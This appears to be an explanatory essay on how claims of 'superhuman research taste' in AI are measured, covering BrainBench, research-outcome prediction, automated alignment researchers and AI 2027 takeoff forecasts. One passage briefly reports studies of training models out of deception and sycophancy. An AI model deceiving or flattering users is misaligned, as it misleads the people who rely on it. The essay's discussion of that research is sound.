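Abstracts differ in difficulty, so the share of experts who are right varies from one abstract to another. With an individual average of 63.4 percent, a majority vote of five experts has an expected score of at most about 76 percent. It reaches that maximum if no expert is right on about 12 percent of the abstracts and 72 percent of experts are right on each of the others. The models would therefore probably have beaten a simple vote of five.

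A much larger panel could score higher or lower than the AI. It would correctly judge nearly every abstract that most experts judge correctly, so its score depends on how the experts' mistakes are distributed across abstracts. Two made-up distributions with the same average individual score show how much the panel's score could vary.

| Easier abstracts | Harder abstracts | Individual average | Very large panel |
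|---|---|---|---|
| 85% of the test, 70% of experts right | 15% of the test, 26% of experts right | 63.4% | about 85% |
| 60% of the test, 80% of experts right | 40% of the test, 38.5% of experts right | 63.4% | about 60% |

In the first case, the large panel would beat the models' 81.4 percent, and in the second it would score far below it. BrainBench therefore supports a claim about individuals and, by calculation, about very small panels, but not about neuroscience as a field.

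### What the neuroscience result measures

BrainBench counts as outcome-scored because its answers are the results that researchers reported, though some published findings don't replicate. The test also starts from a study that someone has already chosen and a journal has accepted, so it doesn't measure the ability to tell whether a result will matter.

A small model was enough to match the average expert. Luo and colleagues trained GPT-2, a model from 2019, entirely on neuroscience publications, and it scored 63 percent. A version about six times as large scored 72 percent. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models also did very well when trained on scientific text with the order reversed. This suggests that the models learn which kinds of results tend to go with which kinds of methods, without having to follow an argument as a human reader would.

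Those regularities extend beyond the wording of the results. The models did much worse when they saw only the sentences that differed between the versions, so they were using the background and methods too. Luo and colleagues found no sign that the models had memorised the abstracts.

The humans could still add to the models' judgments, because humans and models mostly found different abstracts hard. The correlation in difficulty between humans and models was only 0.15, compared with 0.75 between one model and another. In *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024) combined the answers of up to three models and one human. They used a statistical procedure to learn how much weight to give each member, and each answer counted for more when its source was more confident.

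Adding a human improved every team of models, even though the human was less accurate than the models. The benefit became unreliable when the procedure didn't use confidence. However, Yáñez and colleagues chose weaker models and a set of abstracts on which the gap was smaller, because a human can add little to a far better partner. They also never put two humans on a team, so their study doesn't provide the missing panel score either.

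### Predicting which AI idea will win

BrainBench scored people individually. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) instead pooled experts' predictions of which of two AI research ideas would do better on benchmarks. The human comparison covered 45 pairs of ideas in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text. Wen and colleagues recruited five researchers with a relevant background for each of five topics. These experts had each published between 2 and 90 papers, and they spent about nine minutes on each judgment.

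The AI system was a version of GPT-4.1 that Wen and colleagues had fine-tuned on 6,000 older pairs with known results. It could also search for earlier papers. The results on the 45 pairs were as follows.

| Judge | Correct out of 45 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of five experts | 22 | 48.9% |
| Best expert on each topic | 27 | 60.0% |
| AI system | 29 | 64.4% |

The system got seven more pairs right than the panel and two more than the best experts. With so few pairs, both margins are uncertain. Someone tossing a coin would get at least 29 pairs right about 4 percent of the time.

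The panel's score shows that pooling doesn't help when the members know almost nothing about the answer. Individual experts sided with their own group's majority 75 percent of the time, but five people tossing coins would do so 69 percent of the time, because each person's own vote counts toward the majority. The experts therefore had little shared information for pooling to use.

Wen and colleagues give no average for individual experts. They treat the 60 percent as a ceiling on human performance, since they chose the best expert on each topic after seeing everyone's results. Selecting that way would give about 69 percent on average even if five people guessed independently on nine pairs. The experts' 60 percent is lower than that, so it is no evidence that even the best of them could predict these results. Finding a good forecaster would require selecting people on one set of pairs and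 testing them on another. Whoever was selected might score well above 60 percent on the second set, or no better than chance.

The system scored 77 percent on the full test of 1,585 pairs, but humans judged only 45 of them. Comparing that figure with the experts' 48.9 percent would be misleading, because the system also scored lower on those 45 pairs. In one respect, the scoring was stricter for the system, which judged every pair in both orders and got no credit if its answers conflicted.

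Fine-tuning made most of the difference. GPT-4.1 scored about 52 percent without it, even with the same search tool. The much older GPT-3.5 improved only from 45.0 to 53.7 percent with the same training, so the examples alone weren't enough. Training GPT-4.1 to write out its own reasoning before answering left it at 48 percent.

### Is the answer key really independent of the field?

The correct answers came from tables in published papers, and researchers seldom publish a paper in which their new method loses. A judge could therefore do well by working out which idea was the paper's own and choosing it.

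Wen and colleagues checked for this kind of shortcut. The system was about as accurate when the older idea had won as when the newer one had. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas didn't mislead it. They also tested 289 other possible biases suggested by a language model. The system was robust to 255 of them, although it somewhat overrated complex and specialised ideas.

The unpublished projects are a better check because no journal or conference had selected them. Researchers had spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each idea. The system got 21 of 33 pairs right, or 63.6 percent. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8 percent of the time, so the result is encouraging but weak. No human forecasters judged these pairs.

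*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) extends the approach with a large set of results from Papers with Code, a site that tracked which methods scored best on AI benchmarks. Small fine-tuned models matched or beat frontier models. This result only compares models with each other, so it doesn't show how they would do against either human baseline.

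Five experts who each spend nine minutes on a pair don't represent the field's opinion well. A prediction market with several hundred researchers would represent it better, and the organisers could run it before anyone carried out the experiments.

### Comparing finished research

Some studies compare the research itself by having the AI and the humans work on the same problem and scoring their results on a benchmark. These outcome-scored tests measure the whole process of having ideas, trying them and keeping what works, so a researcher with mediocre taste and a hundred attempts can beat one with excellent taste and five. If 5 percent of a researcher's ideas work, five attempts give a 23 percent chance of at least one success, and a hundred attempts give more than 99 percent. Doubling the success rate to 10 percent raises the chance with five attempts to only 41 percent.

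Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had Claude agents work on a problem in AI alignment: how to train a strong model when the only available teacher is a weaker one. They scored each method by how much of the gap it closed:

performance gap recovered = (method − weak teacher) / (strong model trained on true answers − weak teacher)

If the weak teacher is right 60 percent of the time and the strong model would reach 80 percent when trained on true answers, a method that gets the strong model to 65 percent recovers 0.25 of the gap.

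Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best result was 0.23. Nine agents reached 0.97 in five days, but the two groups differed in several ways.

| | Humans | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Number working | 2 | 9 |
| Time | 7 days each | 800 hours in total |
| Task | tune four existing methods | invent and test any method |
| Outside help | published methods | the same methods, plus assigned starting directions |

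At eight hours a day, the two researchers would have worked 112 hours between them, about a seventh of the agents' total. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, and they shared their code and findings through a forum. Their computing and model use cost about $18,000. A company might still consider that a bargain, but the test didn't compare one researcher with one agent.

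Each agent in the more successful team was given a different research direction at the start. When the agents had to find their own, they soon crowded into a few approaches and progressed more slowly. So part of the research taste, the judgment about where to look, came from outside the agents.

The agents' result can also be compared with the field, since the four human-tuned methods came from published work. On this dataset, the agents found a much better method than those four. Their best idea also worked on mathematics and coding problems, while another worked on mathematics but failed on code. When the team tried one of the top ideas in Anthropic's own large-scale training, the improvement was half a point, within the range of noise. So it isn't clear that the agents produced a better general method.

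### Tested ideas against untested ones

Chen, Wen and Kirchner later extended the approach to more failures in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They had agents look for ways to train models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents proposed both the training methods and the data, and had to avoid damaging the model's other abilities. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap to perfect performance on deception, compared with 20 percent for human researchers. For example, a model that had behaved honestly in 60 percent of the tests would improve to 94 percent with the agents' method and 68 percent with the humans'.

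Anthropic attributes the agents' result to iterative testing, so comparing the two figures directly may mislead. An agent can see that its first idea closes 15 percent of the gap, change the data and try again. A human idea that isn't tested and revised in the same way will probably do worse, even if it was the better idea at the start. The figures measure how useful the agents' whole process was, not who had better judgment before the testing began.

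A fairer test of taste would score both sides' first choices, or give each side the same number of trials. To claim that the agents beat the best researcher, the organisers would also have to develop the best human idea as thoroughly as the agents developed theirs. For a panel baseline, the researchers would need to share results and choose together which ideas to pursue, as the agents in the earlier study did.

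Proposals can also compete before anyone tests them. In December 2025, Baig and colleagues entered two AI-written proposals in a real selection round for a research fellowship. The selectors didn't know that an AI had written them. One came last and the other came 37th out of 74. Baig and colleagues had picked the two from 40 that the AI had produced, so even the 37th-place result partly reflects human taste. The selectors judged the proposals before the ideas were tested, so they may have undervalued some that would have worked well in practice, but the human proposals faced the same risk.

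### What forecasting tournaments do better

Forecasting tournaments about elections, prices and other public events offer a clearer way to report results. Entrants state probabilities, and the organisers score them after the events, commonly with the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 80 percent for an event that happens scores 0.04.

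Since many people answer the same questions, organisers can calculate several baselines from one set of forecasts. Suppose 200 people and an AI enter, with these average scores:

| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Typical entrant | 0.21 |
| AI | 0.15 |
| Average forecast of all 200 people | 0.14 |
| Winner | 0.13 |

The AI has beaten the typical forecaster but lost to both the crowd and the best individual. Wen and colleagues describe an earlier system for predicting world events as "human-level", but that phrase could fit any of the last three rows, and readers would learn much more from knowing which one.

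Even an AI that finishes first in a short tournament may not be the best forecaster, because the winner is usually both skilled and lucky. A company that enters ten versions of its model has ten chances to be lucky. The crowd's average is a steadier comparator because it doesn't depend on picking someone after the results are in.

Research tests could copy this format if the same people judged every item and the organisers published the individual scores alongside the pooled forecast. The format would work best for quick experiments.

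The table below sets out the results for research under each comparator.

| Test | Answer key | Human comparator | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *TASTE* | verdict: one researcher's preference after discussion | individual researchers | best model behind, 60% to 77% |
| *TASTE* | same | larger panel | not measured |
| *TastyBench* | verdict: speed of citation | none | no human result |
| BrainBench | outcome: published finding | individual neuroscientists | models ahead, 81.4% to 63.4% |
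| BrainBench | same | panel of about five | no score published; a simple majority could be expected to reach 76% at most |
| BrainBench | same | neuroscience as a field | not measured |
| AI idea pairs | outcome: benchmark results | majority of five experts | system ahead, 64.4% to 48.9% |
| AI idea pairs | same | best expert on each topic, chosen afterwards | system ahead by two pairs, 64.4% to 60.0% |
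| AI idea pairs | same | AI research as a field | not measured |
| Weak-to-strong training | outcome: gap recovered | two researchers tuning published methods | nine agents ahead, 0.97 to 0.23, with more hours and more freedom |
| Reducing deception | outcome: safety benchmarks | human researchers' ideas | agents ahead, 85% to 20%, after iterative testing |

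## What "superhuman research taste" asserts in definitions and forecasts

On BrainBench, models were more accurate than the average neuroscientist, and a journalist could call that superhuman. AI researchers and forecasters define the term more strictly, but they disagree about whom an AI has to beat.

### Where definitions set the bar

Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) often compare AI with ordinary educated people. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires an AI to match "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes testing AI systems against a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Few people in such a sample have ever chosen a research project, so an AI could match them without much research taste.

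The "Levels of AGI" scheme in *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) compares AI systems with people who have the relevant skill. A "Competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" system the 90th and an "Exceptional" one the 99th. A "Superhuman" system "outperforms 100% of humans". For research taste, the skilled adults would presumably be working researchers, so a superhuman system would have to beat every researcher in the world, which is the best-individual baseline applied to the largest possible group.

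*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), part of the *AI 2027* project, defines a superhuman AI researcher as a system that does "the job of the best human AI researcher" faster, and at a cost low enough for a company to run many copies. "Best" here means the best at one AI company. The forecast's definition of artificial superintelligence sets a higher bar, the best professional in a whole field, but this is still a single person.

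Of these definitions, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "collective superintelligence" comes closest to a field baseline. "Collective" describes the AI, which is a system of many smaller intellects whose combined performance far exceeds that of any existing cognitive system. Because Bostrom treats companies and academic communities as collective intelligences, such an AI would presumably have to outperform them too.

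### Better than 97.7 percent of researchers

A hypothetical example shows how far apart these bars can be. Suppose a single number captures research taste and is normally distributed among researchers. A model two standard deviations above the mean then beats 97.7 percent of them. Morris and colleagues would call it "Expert" because it falls between the 90th percentile (1.28 standard deviations above the mean) and the 99th (2.33).

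Whether it also beats the best researcher depends on the size of the group.

| Researchers in the group | Expected taste of the best one, in standard deviations above the mean | Expected number better than the model | Chance that the model beats them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 79% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 23 | about 1 in 10 billion |

The model would probably be the best judge at a ten-person start-up, but in a field of 1,000, about 23 people would be better. So one company could truthfully say that this model beats its best researcher while another truthfully says it doesn't.

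The members' individual scores don't determine where a panel would fall on this scale, because a panel can judge better or worse than its best member. Suppose three researchers estimate the value of a proposal, with independent errors that average zero. If their expected squared errors are 4, 9 and 9, the average of their estimates has an expected squared error of 2.4, which is better than the best member's 4. If they are 1, 16 and 16, the average has an expected squared error of 3.7, and the panel would do better to use the first researcher's estimate alone, provided the members knew who that was.

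### Taste as a multiplier

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, which replaced the *AI 2027* forecasts in December 2025, gives the median researcher a taste of 1. A researcher with a taste of 2 gets twice as much value from each experiment. The model then calculates

research effort = taste × experiment throughput

where throughput depends on the company's coding labour and computing power. Doubling taste therefore helps as much as doubling the rate of experiments.

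The forecasters assume that taste follows a lognormal distribution, in which each standard deviation multiplies taste by the same factor. A researcher at the 99.9th percentile, about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, has a taste of 3.70. For someone z standard deviations above the median,

taste = 3.70^(z/3.1)

Each standard deviation multiplies taste by about 1.5, so a model at two standard deviations would have a taste of about 2.3.

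Some differences look smaller as multipliers than as percentiles. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* includes a guess that the first AI able to match a company's best coder would have at least the taste of a median researcher. Kokotajlo and Lifland's companion forecast puts that AI's taste at the 25th percentile. The multiplier is 1 for the median and 0.75 for the 25th percentile.

There is little data on how widely researchers' taste varies. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight acquaintances who worked or had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research at their company would go if everyone were as good as its best researcher rather than its median one. The median answer was 6.25 times faster, including a factor of 3.25 from choosing better experiments.

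Kokotajlo and Lifland also cite differences in salaries. However, Epoch AI's *Economics of superstar AI researchers* points out that top researchers know trade secrets and often manage teams, which may explain part of their pay. Its author doesn't know of a good way to measure researchers' quality.

### Beyond the human range

The AI Futures model expresses an AI's taste in the same units, standard deviations. In the model, taste improves as the AI's effective compute (training compute adjusted for improvements in methods) grows. The forecasters estimated the rate of improvement from how quickly AI systems had moved through the human range on other measures.

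They use the same scale to define a "superintelligent AI researcher", which is twice as far above the top researcher as the top researcher is above the median. That is about 9.3 standard deviations above the median, with a taste of 3.70³, or about 51. Under a normal distribution, we would expect no one who has ever lived to reach that level, so there is no human to compare it with.

A commenter on the forecast wondered whether someone nine standard deviations above the median could find ideas 50 times better. One of the developers replied that the model includes limits that slow the growth of taste at high levels. The developer also cited a survey of 12 people, whose answers implied that each standard deviation adds about as much near the top of the human range as lower down. But the developer advised taking the survey "with a huge grain of salt", and even a much larger survey could only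 describe taste within the human range.

### Averaging a laboratory

In the AI Futures model, a company's taste is the mean of its researchers' taste after AIs replace everyone they surpass. If five researchers have tastes of 0.5, 0.8, 1.0, 1.5 and 3.7, the mean is 1.5. An AI with a taste of 1.0 replaces the two weakest and raises the mean to 1.64. An AI with a taste of 3.0 replaces everyone but the best and raises it to 3.14. So as AIs improve, the company's taste rises slowly at first and faster later.

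The December forecast compares its superhuman AI researcher with a laboratory in which every researcher is as skilled as the top one. If a group's taste is the mean of its members' scores, this team baseline is equivalent to the best-individual baseline for taste, because the mean of a thousand scores of 3.70 is still 3.70.

The same commenter objected that the top 0.3 percent of researchers probably contribute more than their share, because they can set research directions. In a laboratory of 1,000, these three people would supply only about 1 percent of the total taste when taste is averaged across researchers. But if they decide which projects get computing power, a good decision improves the experiments that hundreds of other people run.

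The developers largely accepted the objection. One replied that they had intended to replace the mean with something else but hadn't had time. A more faithful version would be complicated because it would have to track the computing budget each person or AI controls. The same developer added that the model doesn't really represent how human and AI taste might complement each other.

### How a team baseline would move the forecast

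If a laboratory chooses experiments better than its average member does, AI needs better judgment to match the laboratory and can improve its choices less. The table shows three ways of combining taste, using the AI Futures model's spread of 3.70 between the median and top researchers. The middle row uses Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimate that a real company already gets half the benefit of going from all-median to all-best staff. They count that benefit in doublings, so halving it means taking the square root, which gives 2.5 for a factor of 6.25 and 1.92 for a factor of 3.70.

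| How the laboratory combines taste | Its taste today | Percentile an AI must reach to match it | Gain if everyone had the top researcher's taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all researchers | 1.09 | 58th | 3.4 times |
| Halfway between all-median and all-best | 1.92 | 94th | 1.9 times |
| Best researcher makes every choice | 3.70 | 99.9th | none |

With each row down the table, AI matches the laboratory later and speeds up its research less when it does. A team baseline would therefore lengthen the forecast period between the automation of coding and the first superhuman AI researcher, but finding out by how much would require rerunning the model. If discussion makes a laboratory's choices better than its best member's, replacing everyone with AIs at that member's level would make the choices worse.

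The rule matters less once AIs have replaced all the researchers, because then the laboratory's taste is the AI's taste in every row. In 38 percent of the December simulations, improvements in taste alone would make each doubling of research speed come faster than the last. That result depends on how quickly the AI's taste improves and how quickly new ideas become harder to find. A team baseline would mainly delay the start of this process.

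AI copies can also pool their judgments, which would shorten the forecast timeline. In one breakdown, Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that having so many AI researchers would improve research taste by a factor of 2 to 8, while each one being better would improve it by a factor of 1.5 to 5. They distrusted that breakdown because it implied that AI research would go 417 times faster.

Kokotajlo and Lifland put more weight on another calculation, in which running researchers at 30 times the speed makes progress 7 times faster. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies this by 3, and making them all as good as the best multiplies it by 2.5, for a total of about 52. They then halve the figure to 26 because copies of one AI would share blind spots that a varied staff would not. The forecast therefore depends heavily on how much a team gains from its members' differences, and they call the size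 of this reduction a wild guess.

### Matching the baseline to the decision

A manager deciding whether to fill one post with a person or a model should compare the model with the people she could hire. For a junior post, she should compare it with a typical candidate, and for a senior post, with the best available candidate. This works for the first few posts. But if the model fills ninety posts out of a hundred, its blind spots affect most of the laboratory's work, and she needs to compare one whole laboratory with another.

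We could test whether AI outperforms a laboratory by giving both the same computing power and time, then comparing what they discover. The laboratory should have its usual tools. Morris and colleagues similarly would compare self-driving cars with drivers who have modern safety technology, since that is the realistic alternative. Many researchers already consult AI models, so a laboratory without them would be an outdated comparison.

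Overall accuracy can mislead a funder who is deciding whether to trust a model that disagrees with a field's consensus. Suppose the model answers 85 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly, the consensus answers 80 percent correctly, and their mistakes are independent. The model is right and the consensus wrong on 0.85 × 0.20 = 17 percent of questions, and the reverse is true on 0.15 × 0.80 = 12 percent. So when they disagree, the model is right 17 times out of 29, or about 59 percent of the time.

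If the model and the field tend to make the same mistakes, the share of disagreements in which the model is right will be different, so the funder needs a record of past disagreements that experiments have settled. How high the share must be depends on the stakes. A cheap experiment with a large possible benefit could be worth running even if the model were right in only a fifth of disagreements, but abandoning a treatment that doctors trust would require a share much higher than 59 percent.

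### One career or a whole field

The one-career baseline suits hiring and staffing, where managers choose between individuals. It is also much easier to measure, because testers can recruit individual researchers but not a whole field. They can give those researchers the same instructions, answer format and tools as the AI, as *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* recommends. Testing individuals also avoids disputes about how many people to pool and whether to average their scores or let them discuss their answers.

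A researcher taking a test alone has learned from other people's experiments, as the transmission rate describes, but unlike at work, she can't ask a colleague whether a proposal has an obvious flaw. Her score may therefore understate how well the company would choose without AI.

The argument for the field baseline is that scientists make progress as communities, and a model's training data already contains much of what those communities have learned. A model that beats one scientist has therefore drawn on the work of thousands of others, like a student with an open textbook who outscores one working from memory.

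A field is hard to use as a baseline in practice because it has no single opinion to score. Its members disagree, and their judgment changes as they learn and start using AI themselves. A prediction market or a large panel can approximate the field's opinion on a particular question. The field is also too high a standard for many decisions, since a company with fifty researchers never had the whole field's judgment available when it chose its experiments.

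For forecasts of how fast AI research will go, a laboratory seems a better baseline than a single researcher or the whole field. Laboratories decide which experiments get computing power, and their choices reflect both how good their researchers are and how well they work together. But the available tests mostly measure individuals or small panels, so forecasters have to guess how those results translate to a laboratory.

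### What a claim should report

A claim of superhuman taste should first specify which humans the AI is being compared with. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, is a useful starting point. Under the standard, developers state how many people took part in the human baseline, their qualifications and how the testers recruited them. Developers without a human baseline explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible and provide another reference point, such as expert judgments.

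The skill of the people used as a baseline can vary even within one test. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, times people on tasks and uses those times to measure how long a task an AI can complete. Kokotajlo notes in the December forecast that more skilled people tended to do the longer tasks, so the human baseline changes with task length. He hopes test organisers will routinely publish their participants' skill levels and completion times.

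The number of people pooled and the pooling method should come next. "Experts scored 60 percent" could mean the average of fifty individuals, a majority vote of five, or the best of twenty, chosen after the results were in. *STREAM (ChemBio)* covers part of this by having developers justify any summary of human scores other than the mean, unless they summarise the AI's results in the same way.

The claim should also specify what the judgments are scored against, since a model that beats humans at predicting editors' decisions may be no better than them at predicting the results of experiments. It should state how much time, how many attempts, how much computing power, and what access to tools or colleagues each side gets. The AI Futures model sets such limits for its "automated coder", which has to match all of a company's human coders working without AI, while using no more than 5 percent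 of the company's computing power.
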